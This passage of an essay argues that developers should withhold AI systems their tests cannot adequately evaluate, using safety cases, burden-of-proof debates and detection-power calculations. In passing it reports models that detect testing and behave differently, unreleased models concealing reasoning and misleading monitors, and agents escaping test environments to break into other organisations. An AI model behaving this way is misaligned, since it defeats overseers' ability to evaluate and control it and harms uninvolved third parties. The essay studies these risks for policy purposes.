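# Withholding AI systems that cannot be adequately evaluated

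## What does it mean that an AI system cannot be adequately evaluated?

Developers' tests sometimes cannot settle whether an AI system is safe enough to release. In a hypothetical case, a company builds a bookkeeping agent that reads invoices, pays them and corrects the ledger without anyone checking each step. Before testing it, the engineers make ten copies and put a different serious defect into each. For example, one copy pays any invoice that quotes an old order number, and another deletes records when the ledger does not balance. The company's test suite exposes only two of the ten defective copies. The real agent then passes every test in the same suite, but the engineers still cannot tell whether it has a serious defect that the suite would miss.

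A company might never have seen its AI agent do anything wrong, yet be unable to say with much confidence that it wouldn't. Because it could not find out enough about the agent, the company could withhold it from the market, temporarily or permanently. Real developers now face a similar choice. In November 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees were asking whether their companies' unreleased models had become too powerful for the public, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

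### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Post-training then refines the model, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Developers typically alternate between refining and testing until the model meets their specifications. To turn a model such as GPT-5 into a system such as ChatGPT, they add an interface, filters, web access and often scaffolding, which is software that lets the model plan ahead and use tools.

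Internal deployment means the developer's own staff use the system for real work. External deployment, or release, means people outside the company can use it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models in-house to automate AI research, with limited external oversight. The version staff use may also differ from the one customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists differences in configuration, privileged access and the stakes of the work.

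Evaluation, in the broad sense, is any procedure for learning what an AI system can do or tends to do, and developers run several kinds. Capability tests measure what it can do. They often use proxies because evaluators cannot test the outcome of concern directly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an amateur who builds a bioweapon with a model's help. Evaluators can instead check whether the model helps somebody pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. Behaviour tests measure what the system tends to do with its abilities, which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats as a separate measurement.

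In red-teaming, people or automated tools attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, adapting their attacks to that system. Interpretability researchers study the inside of the model to try to explain how it produces an output, but Bengio and colleagues judge their techniques still unreliable. A developer can also run a monitored trial, in which some users work with the system under observation. A trial comes closest to real conditions, but it exposes people to any flaws in the system.

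"Passing" an evaluation can be good or bad. A model that passes a test of dangerous ability has shown that ability, so its developer hopes it will fail, whereas a developer wants its model to pass a behaviour test. The term "clean result" avoids this ambiguity by meaning that the evaluators found neither a dangerous ability nor a defect.

### Acceptable, unacceptable, undetermined

After an AI system has been evaluated, the evidence may support the claim that it is acceptably safe for its intended use, or the claim that it is not. As an example of the second outcome, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026 because it failed internal tests of safety and alignment. If the evidence supports neither claim, the result is undetermined.

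Anthropic (2026) described a real case, which it called the "zone of ambiguity", when it revised its safety policy in February of that year. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either, because a model that answers questions about biology cannot necessarily help a non-expert make a bioweapon, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) points out. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models arrive before such studies finish.

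In public debate, people tend to treat an undetermined result as one of the other two. They take a developer's report that its tests found no evidence of danger to mean that the model is safe, or a report that it cannot rule out a danger to mean that the model is dangerous. An undetermined result does not mean a medium level of risk either, because it describes the evidence rather than the system. The bookkeeping agent may have no serious defect, or it may have one of the eight kinds that the suite missed, and the test record would be the same in both cases.

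Evaluability, which the company lacks, is the extent to which the available evaluations can settle the questions a deployment decision depends on.

### What a clean result is worth

CeSIA's *Limitations*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, points out that an evaluation can confirm that a model has some ability but cannot conclusively prove that it lacks one. A decision about release, however, depends on degrees of confidence, and finding no defect raises confidence that there is none if the test had a fair chance of finding one. An evaluation's detection power is the probability that it finds a serious defect when one is present.

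Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that, before testing, the engineers put the chance of a serious defect in the bookkeeping agent at 20 per cent, and suppose that the suite never raises a false alarm. Write $p$ for that initial chance and $d$ for the detection power. After a clean result, the chance of a defect is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

The numerator is the chance that the agent is defective and the suite misses it. The denominator adds the chance that the agent is sound. With $d = 0.2$, the rate at which the suite caught the planted defects, the clean result lowers the chance of a defect from 20 per cent to about 17 per cent. With $d = 0.9$, it would have lowered it to about 2.4 per cent. The company would receive the same report, with no failures, in both cases. Both figures assume that planted defects are about as hard to find as real ones, which is a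 large assumption.

Adding more tests of the same sort helps less than one might hope, since they may all share a blind spot. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found this problem in Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. For each body of evidence, the reviewers asked whether it was more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They took the model's poor results on DeepMind's stealth tests as moderate support for the narrow claim that it does not reliably show the stealth of the most skilled humans on those tasks. They found only weak support for the claim that mattered, that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They also judged the stealth tests less independent of one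 another than their number suggested. They put no figures on these judgments in their main text because the necessary probabilities are highly subjective, and the same caution applies to the bookkeeping sum.

### A question, a use and a set of tools

Those two claims about stealth differ because how well any model can be evaluated depends on the question, the use and the tools. The same model can be evaluated well in one setting and very little in another.

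If a company offers a model only as a translator, bilingual readers can check a large sample of its translations, the sampled texts can resemble what customers will send, and most errors affect only the text. The same model is harder to evaluate as an agent with an internet connection, permission to run code and a task that lasts all night. What it encounters then depends on its own earlier actions and on websites that its developer has never seen, and the damage may appear hours after the step that caused it. Tests that settle whether the translator is fit for use therefore don't settle whether the agent is. The difficulty also depends on what is being tested. Even for the translator, it is much easier to find out whether it is accurate on hotel brochures than whether a patient attacker could get weapons advice out of it.

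Tools can change both what a model can do and what it can damage. According to CeSIA, GPT-4 at first appeared unable to play the video game Minecraft, but played it effectively once researchers had built suitable scaffolding. A developer's assessment can therefore go out of date even if the model doesn't change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a system assessed under restricted access may present different risks when someone connects it to more powerful tools, offers it to different users or moves it into another institution.

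Barrett and colleagues had trouble establishing what DeepMind had assessed. DeepMind's paper did not specify whether its claim covered only the bare model or also scaffolding, long-term memory and tools. It applied the claim to "internal deployment" without detailing which teams would use the model or for what, and Google has approximately 185,000 employees. Without these details, it is hard to say what conditions a test would have to match.

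A developer can therefore sometimes resolve an undetermined result by narrowing how the system is used. If the bookkeeping agent may only draft payments and a clerk must approve each one, the copy that pays invoices with old order numbers is far less dangerous, and the company may already have enough evidence for this narrower use without new tests. But the clerk has to read the drafts, and people who supervise automated systems tend to trust them too much.

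### Four sources of an undetermined result

Where narrowing is not an option, it helps to know why the evidence settles so little, because the remedies differ.

Sometimes there are too few trials to detect a rare failure. If the bookkeeping agent pays a fraudulent invoice once in ten thousand tasks, a test of five hundred tasks has only about a 5 per cent chance of catching it. Building the tasks and running agents on them are both slow and expensive. In one study of AI research skills that CeSIA cites, the human comparison group alone spent more than 568 hours on seven tasks.

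Running more trials does not fix a test that is too easy or faulty. Many benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare systems, rely on multiple-choice questions that a model can get right by shortcuts. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of language models that researchers had further trained to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores resembled those of more reliable models. Trivial formatting details can also shift a score. According to CeSIA, numbering the answer options instead of lettering them can change accuracy by around 5 percentage points. A test may also fall short in elicitation, the effort to bring out a system's full ability. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends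 reading capability results as lower bounds, since better prompts or scaffolding might bring out more.

A third difficulty is that the system may behave differently in tests than in use, for instance because the model can detect that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Even many well-designed tests would then show mainly how the system behaves when tested.

Lastly, an evaluation can miss harms that nobody thought to test for. DeepMind's argument about Gemini rested on a theory that an AI would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, to cause severe harm. DeepMind tested for those two things. Barrett and colleagues responded with two accidents that involved no stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls. In July 2024, a faulty update from the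 security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. An AI system about to make a similar mistake could pass every test for stealth, and adding more stealth tests would not help. Somebody would have to think of the other harm first, or discover it in a monitored trial small enough to keep the damage tolerable.

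### Safety cases, capability thresholds and the rule-out standard

Developers can base a decision on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The nuclear and aviation industries have long relied on safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: scope, objective, arguments and evidence. The scope specifies the system and the conditions of use. The objective specifies what counts as safe enough, for example a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The arguments connect the evidence to the objective. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe unless the arguments are convincing. A developer with an undetermined result therefore has no adequate safety case for that use, though it may still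 be able to make one for a narrower use.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set one at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some models clearly fall short of such a threshold, but the policy also needs a rule for models whose test results are inconclusive. If Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it. Under this rule-out standard, the developer treats the threshold as crossed unless the evidence shows otherwise. Anthropic replaced that version of its policy in February 2026, but its wording still states the idea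 clearly.

Under the rule-out standard, a developer that cannot rule out a dangerous ability may still release the model after adding safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025, when their tests could not exclude the possibility that their models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This works reasonably well for doubts about ability, because a developer that assumes the worst knows which safeguards to build. But someone then has to evaluate whether the filters and monitors will hold against a determined attacker, and that evaluation may also be inconclusive.

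## Why treat missing evidence as a reason not to deploy?

A developer can therefore end up with a model whose dangerous abilities it cannot rule out, behind safeguards it cannot vouch for. The argument for withholding such a model has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If the developer releases the system, it could cause severe harm.
2. The developer cannot tell whether it will.
3. Some of the harm would fall on people who never agreed to run the risk.
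4. Waiting, or building better tools, could improve the evidence.
5. The developer should therefore withhold the system until it can tell.

The premises are mostly factual, although deciding which harms are severe and what counts as agreeing to a risk requires moral judgment. The conclusion is about what the developer should do, which facts alone cannot establish. The argument therefore also relies on an unstated moral premise that it is wrong to expose others to a possible severe harm without their agreement when one could first find out more. Someone could accept all the facts and still reject the conclusion, for example because they think a large enough benefit justifies the risk.

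Whether the evidence is missing depends on the model. Some people close to the newest models doubt that they can tell what those models will do. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports that sources told Axios in November 2026 that some unreleased models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning or producing misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. Because these accounts are second-hand, they show only that insiders have doubts, not that the doubts are right.

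It is easier to tell whether people agreed to the risk. A business that buys an AI agent accepts some risk in the contract, but a stranger whose computer the agent breaks into does not. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* mentions recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their testing environments and broke into other organisations that had not agreed to take part in a test.

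The premise about waiting is the weakest. Anthropic's long laboratory trial on biological weapons, for instance, still gave ambiguous results. Buhl and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities, and that learning how will take significant research into new techniques. If nobody does that research, a developer could wait for years and learn nothing. If no attainable evidence could settle the question, the argument would support abandoning the system or restricting it to a narrower use rather than waiting.

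### How strong does the evidence have to be?

It can be reasonable to accept one hypothesis and not another even when the evidence for both is equally good. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists never completely verify a hypothesis, so to accept one they have to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We would want stronger evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

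Rudner thought the point applied well beyond quality control. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, why they had not demanded a higher probability, and whether they had consciously asked the question. Researchers make the same choice in routine statistics. Anyone who tests at the 5 per cent level accepts a one in twenty chance of a false alarm when there is nothing to find, and Rudner quoted a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about that figure.

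In the bookkeeping example, the clean result left about a 17 per cent chance of a serious defect. Given the same evidence, the company might accept that chance if the defect could only delay a payment, but not if it could empty a client's account.

Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. Rudner had already answered this kind of objection by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, and so must again have decided that the evidence was good enough. The dispute matters less for a developer, which has to either release the model or withhold it. But Jeffrey's view suggests a sensible division of labour, in which evaluators estimate how likely a severe failure is and somebody with less stake in the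 launch decides what likelihood is tolerable.

### Who has to prove what

How strong the evidence must be is a separate question from who has to supply it. The rule "release unless shown dangerous" lets a developer go ahead until somebody demonstrates a danger, while "withhold unless shown safe" requires the developer to demonstrate safety first. The two rules give different answers only when tests don't settle the matter. In that case, a company following the first rule would release the bookkeeping agent, and a company following the second would withhold it. The philosopher Heather Douglas linked this choice to Rudner's point in a 2009 passage that *Inductive Risk* discusses. She wrote that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly".

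The burden of proof also affects how much evidence anyone gathers. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) describes this effect under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. As the law stood when Sachs wrote, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it, and the law did not require routine risk assessments. Manufacturers therefore had little legal reason to look for evidence of harm, and regulators and the public lacked basic toxicity data for the vast majority of chemicals in cookware, toys, beauty products and food packaging.

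A drug manufacturer has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug, so a company that skips the trials can't sell it. Requiring AI developers to show that their systems are safe would likewise give them a reason to pay for better tests. If they may instead release any system that nobody has shown to be dangerous, weak tests make it easier for them to release one.

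*AI in the UK* (2018), a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, proposed something like the drug rule for AI. It opposed deploying any AI system that could substantially affect an individual's life unless the system could explain its decisions. According to a summary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, *To Lead in AI, House of Lords Urges UK to stay nimble*, witnesses disagreed about the requirement. Some warned that it would stop AI from reaching its full potential in certain critical domains, while others feared that people would be unable to contest decisions that nobody could explain to them.

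The committee's test differs slightly from the one in the argument above. A person who has lost a loan or a job needs an explanation in order to challenge the decision, but even a good explanation of one decision doesn't show how often the system gets others wrong. The explanation may also be false, like the misleading accounts that Axios's sources described. Conversely, doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because large trials have shown what the drugs do. Explanations can make a system easier to evaluate, but other methods may work better for some systems.

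### What carries over from reactors and aircraft

Safety cases place the burden of proof on whoever wants to build or run the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the nuclear industry was the first in Britain to adopt them formally, in 1965. Buhl and colleagues attribute their spread to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally shown that a product was safe by following design rules. After the accidents, critics argued that these rules did not encourage companies to assess the safety of their own systems comprehensively. A safety case requires the developer to make that assessment. An independent reviewer then examines it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether the system may be built or run.

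Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, although most practitioners believe they are. Critics say that safety cases create false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and just as hard to review. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a bad safety case, one that is a bureaucratic exercise confirming what the company had already decided.

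Feakins and colleagues argue that most proposals for frontier AI justify release by the fact that the developer tested a finished model and could not find a problem, and they worry that AI developers are heading towards this practice. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until the system is retired. In aerospace, for example, a system is safe to deploy because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development. Engineers do test what happens when birds hit a propeller, but this is one step among many, and an aircraft maker could not justify deployment only by showing that the plane had not crashed in testing.

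If they are right, a developer cannot meet the burden of proof with clean test results alone, however good the tests are. It would also need evidence from earlier stages, such as what it removed from the training data and which risks its managers considered before choosing a design. This evidence is probably weaker for AI than for aircraft, because engineers specify the parts of a propeller and know how the metal behaves, whereas a developer specifies a training process and then has to find out what it produced. AI developers can easily adopt the default assumption from older industries that a system is unsafe, but they can adopt only some of the methods for overcoming it. Feakins and colleagues point out that if none of those methods carried over, the success of safety cases elsewhere would be no reason to use them for AI.

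Some critics would drop safety cases altogether. Feakins and colleagues discuss the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Still, his complaint seems fair when a developer writes the safety case after choosing a launch date.

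### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the burden of proof to training as well as release. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star". It said that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of AI capability brings new and complex behaviour.

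*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes more of the procedure. Another team member looks for weaknesses in the safety documentation and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the documentation, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, training pauses automatically. The pause applies "withhold unless shown safe" on a small scale, since training cannot continue until somebody has at least looked at the alert.

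In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wrote that implementing the full list would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice, but he doubted that a developer who did so would have a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Among other additions, he wanted OpenAI to count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stops it.

The meaning of "safety case" has become unclear. Two weeks before the guidelines appeared, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that the company already prepared explicit "safety cases" before certain training runs, according to Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) again listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, along with a safety review before a model can advance from research to internal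 use and from there to release. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, which suggests they have some effect. But if OpenAI already writes safety cases and also regards real ones as an aspiration, a document with that title does not establish that a developer has met the burden of proof.

### Objections

The argument requires only enough evidence for the decision at hand, not full understanding. Nobody fully understands any complex system, so requiring full understanding would also mean withdrawing aircraft, drugs and operating systems. Rudner started from the premise that complete verification is impossible, and Sachs notes that shifting the burden of proof does not mean eliminating all risk. The FDA, for example, licenses drugs with known side effects.

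This reply works only if somebody has said what evidence would be enough. Otherwise, the burden of proof is a ban in practice, because nobody knows how to meet it. *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay from Hyperdimensional, describes such a case. The US government had revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable over security fears, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared to be going only to a small set of companies at the government's request. Nobody, including the officials, seemed to know what a developer would have to show to get permission. The essay predicted that the government would refuse every request until it had a standard. OpenAI released the more capable GPT-6 Astra in September, so the refusals evidently did not last.

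A system that nobody can evaluate may be perfectly safe, but the argument for withholding it does not depend on the system being dangerous. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend does wrong even if the other lane turns out to be empty, because the driver could not see that it was. The claim that the system "could" cause severe harm is easier to challenge, since one can imagine almost any software contributing to a disaster. Unless a developer or its critics can describe a reasonably plausible route from the system to the harm, the argument would apply even to a spelling checker. A long record of similar systems in similar use also counts as evidence, and may be enough to settle a question that laboratory tests left open.

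The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a more damaging problem with the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting when the science is uncertain. Governments adopted a weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In 1998, scientists, officials and activists went further in the Wingspread Declaration, which put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. According to the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, the strong version is also not limited to serious or irreversible threats.

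Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argued that the strong version of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Regulation, inaction and everything in between all create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option. Suppose a new model is very good at finding security flaws in hospital software. Criminals may use it to attack hospitals if its developer releases it, but withholding it leaves the flaws in place until somebody else finds them, so the strong version would forbid both.

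Sunstein thought that people overlook this because they consider only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, notice dangers that come easily to mind, and neglect both probabilities and the side effects of regulation. These biases could distort decisions about AI. There will be an inquiry if a released model helps someone shut down a hospital, but probably nobody will ever know if a withheld model would have prevented the attack.

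Sachs replied that Sunstein had attacked a caricature. As Sachs defines it, the strong principle creates a presumption in favour of regulation, which the company can overcome with evidence. It can include a comparison of costs and benefits, as long as the company has to show that the benefits are larger. He pointed out that American law already applies the principle to new drugs and many other things, and still functions. The Wingspread text, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, also calls for an examination of all the alternatives, including no action. Sachs conceded that nobody should apply the strong principle dogmatically to every risk.

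Sachs's reply successfully defends the burden of proof, but the argument stated at the start of this section is still incomplete, because none of its premises rules out the possibility that waiting is itself dangerous. It also needs the factual premise that withholding the system would not expose people to comparable harm. That premise is plausible for an agent that does bookkeeping slightly faster than existing software, but much less so for a model that could detect an epidemic early. For such a model, a developer would have to estimate the harm from both deploying and withholding it.

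Finally, we trust people and institutions without anything like these tests. Some of the difference may be prejudice, since Sunstein notes that unfamiliar risks worry people more than familiar ones, even when the familiar ones are statistically larger. But people in dangerous jobs, such as pilots and surgeons, need years of supervised training and a licence. An accountant has references, a career to lose and a limited number of clients. If one accountant is dishonest, others may still be honest, whereas a defect in an AI model is present in every copy, much as one faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers. Developers could still build trust in AI systems as we do with people, by beginning with a few closely supervised users, limiting what the system can do and extending its permissions as its record grows.

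### Which versions survive?

The weakest version of this policy is an absolute ban, which would keep every AI system off the market until its developer had resolved every serious question about its safety. It would block a translation model because nobody can rule out that a patient attacker might get weapons advice from it, and it ignores whatever people lose in the meantime. The delay would harm people who have not agreed to it, which weakens the argument that no benefit ever justifies imposing an unresolved risk on people without their consent.

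A rule limited to severe and irreversible harms is much easier to defend. Delay is usually reversible, since a developer that withholds a model this month can release it next month, but some releases cannot be undone. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall the copies once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model learned in training. Sunstein's objection is also much weaker when the rule covers only a few kinds of catastrophe, although it still applies whenever delay could also lead to deaths. The main difficulty is deciding which systems the rule covers, because a developer with an undetermined result may not know whether its system is one of them.

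In the version closest to Rudner's argument, the evidence a developer needs increases with the harm the system could do. This fits the moral reasoning best, but it gives the developer a lot of discretion, since the company that wants to sell the system would normally estimate that harm itself. Outsiders can check more easily whether a developer has followed a fixed list of forbidden risks. The two rules can also work together, with a fixed list for the worst harms and a sliding scale for everything else. The company with the bookkeeping agent could then release the version that only drafts payments, but it would need a much better test suite before it let the agent pay invoices by itself.

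## When does waiting cost less than shipping?

Before a company lets its bookkeeping agent pay invoices unsupervised, it needs to know how likely its test suite must be to catch a serious defect if there is one. It can calculate this minimum detection power from how likely such a defect was before testing, how much damage it would do, and what customers lose while the engineers keep testing. If the test suite falls below the minimum, the company should withhold the agent even if it passes every test.

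### Releasing without a test

Let $q$ be the probability that a system has a serious defect. Releasing a sound system brings a benefit $B$, and releasing a defective one causes a loss $L$. Both cover everyone affected, including strangers, and are measured relative to withholding the system, which counts as zero. If the system would prevent deaths, $B$ includes the lives saved. The calculation therefore counts the benefits lost by withholding, which Sunstein complained that the strong precautionary principle ignores.

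Releasing the system at once has an expected value of

$$(1-q)B - qL$$

and this is positive only if

$$q < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

If the loss from a defect would equal the benefit of a sound release, the developer can accept up to a 50 per cent chance of a defect. If the loss would be 40 times the benefit, it can accept only one chance in 41, or about 2.4 per cent. The engineers put the chance of a serious defect in the bookkeeping agent at 20 per cent, so releasing it untested would make sense only if the loss were less than four times the benefit.

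### Releasing after a clean result

Testing takes time, and by the end of it the benefit of a sound system has shrunk to $B'$. Write $s$ for the test's detection power and $f$ for its false-alarm rate, the probability that a sound system fails. The developer releases the system after a clean result and withholds it after a failure. A sound system gets through with probability $(1-q)(1-f)$ and brings $B'$. A defective one slips through with probability $q(1-s)$ and costs $L$. The policy is therefore worth

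$$(1-q)(1-f)B' - q(1-s)L$$

Releasing after a clean result is at least as good as withholding only if

$$s \ge 1 - \frac{(1-q)(1-f)B'}{qL}$$

This is an evaluability threshold derived from the benefit and harm of release. It rises with the chance of a defect and the damage it would do. It also rises when false alarms or delay reduce the benefit, because the developer has less to gain from releasing. The condition is the earlier rule applied to the chance of a defect given the clean result. That chance must not exceed $B'/(B'+L)$.

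As an invented example, suppose that $q$ is 5 per cent, $L$ is 40, $B$ is 1, $B'$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 10 per cent. Releasing the system at once is worth $0.95 - 2 = -1.05$. Releasing it only after a clean test result is worth about +0.57 if the test catches 90 per cent of serious defects, but about −0.23 if it catches half. The threshold is a detection rate of about 62 per cent, so a developer with the weaker test should withhold the system even if the test finds nothing wrong.

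The bookkeeping suite, which caught two of the ten planted defects, does even worse. If we ignore delay and false alarms, a clean result from that suite raises the loss the company can tolerate only from four times the benefit to five. A suite with 90 per cent detection power would raise it to forty times the benefit.

For catastrophic harms, the formula comes close to a ban on release. If $L$ were 4,000 in the illustration and nothing else changed, the test would have to catch 99.6 per cent of serious defects. A developer could then justify release only by showing that a defect was very unlikely even before testing, or that the benefit was also enormous.

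### Disagreement about the inputs

Now suppose that someone puts the same system's chance of a serious defect at 1 per cent instead of 5. Releasing it untested is then worth +0.59, and the threshold falls below zero, so the system would be worth releasing after a clean result from any test, however weak. Two people in the same company could agree on the value of every outcome and still reach opposite conclusions. They may have no good way to settle the disagreement, because a new kind of model has no long record of similar systems from which to estimate a defect rate.

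A better test makes this disagreement matter less. With the other numbers as before, the best policy depends on $q$ as follows:

| Available test | Release at once | Test, and release after a clean result | Withhold even after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $q$ below 2.4% | Not possible | $q$ above 2.4% (no test to pass) |
| Catches 50% of defects | $q$ below 0.9% | 0.9% to 3.9% | $q$ above 3.9% |
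| Catches 90% of defects | $q$ below 0.5% | 0.5% to 16.8% | $q$ above 16.8% |

Someone who puts the chance of a defect at 3 per cent and someone who puts it at 15 per cent would disagree about releasing a system that had passed the weaker test, but both would release one that had passed the stronger test. I think this is the best practical reason to spend money on detection power, since a developer can estimate $s$ by planting defects but has no comparable way to estimate $q$.

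The other inputs are also open to dispute. Doubling $L$ from 40 to 80 in the original illustration raises the threshold from 0.62 to 0.81. The calculation also treats customers' gains and strangers' losses as interchangeable. Anyone who thinks it is worse to harm people who never agreed to the risk should give their losses extra weight, which again raises the threshold.

### The value of keeping the choice open

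Suppose a developer's current test catches half of all serious defects, and another year of research would produce one that catches 90 per cent. During that year, the benefit of releasing a sound system would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. Releasing after today's clean result is worth −0.23 and abandoning the system is worth zero, but waiting for the better test is worth about +0.23. If the research had a 50 per cent chance of success, waiting would still be worth about +0.11 before the cost of the research, because the developer could abandon the system if the research failed.

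Delaying a decision until more is known has what economists call option value. Arrow and Fisher described it in 1974, as did Henry, and Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book applied it to business investment. Option value is largest when the decision is hard to reverse and better evidence is coming, so a developer that could easily undo a release would gain less by waiting.

The value of releasing a model at once therefore depends heavily on how the developer releases it. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, notices the trouble early and withdraws access after a tenth of the damage, $L$ falls from 40 to 4, and releasing at once is worth +0.75 even when $q$ is 5 per cent. If it publishes the weights instead, it can't recall them, so $L$ stays at 40 and releasing at once is worth −1.05. A developer that wants to publish the weights can therefore offer hosted access first and publish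 them once it has learned from that.

Hosted access is only partly reversible, though. Withdrawing a model does not return stolen money, and the developer gets no early warning of a defect that does all its damage in one night or stays hidden for a year. Customers may also have reorganised their work around the model by the time the developer withdraws it.

### Economic models of slower adoption

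In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) extended this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be harmful. If the harm appears, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. They suggest that schools might be unable to roll back the use of language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come, but it looks less likely with each year that passes without one. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly, starting in the sectors where it could do the least damage, and to speed up as confidence grows.

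Acemoglu and Lensman worked through an example in which the chance of a disaster was 20 per cent, the average wait for it was 20 years, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Damages ranged from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption took about 40 years when the new technology improved by 2.6 per cent a year, against 2 per cent for the old one, and almost 60 years when it improved by 3.8 per cent. Faster improvement justified more caution because the potential damage also grew faster, and because a short delay costs relatively little when most of the benefit lies far in the future. In the abstract of the journal version (2024), they limit this result to large damages.

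These decades follow largely from the assumption that people learn slowly, and they are not a forecast for AI. With the same numbers, after twenty years without a disaster, the chance of one would still be about 8 per cent. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same speed whether or not anybody uses the technology, which they call a simplification.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaced that assumption. In his two-period model, harm shows only when people use the technology, and wider use makes it more likely to show. If society can reverse adoption, it then has a reason to adopt faster, because it finds any harm in the first period and stops in the second. Let $b$ be the benefit in each period, $d$ the damage if the technology is harmful, and $\delta$ the weight on the second period. Without learning,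 adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below $b/d$. With learning, the limit rises to

$$\frac{(1+\delta)b}{d+\delta b}$$

The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff from which Gans derives the limit gives a plus.

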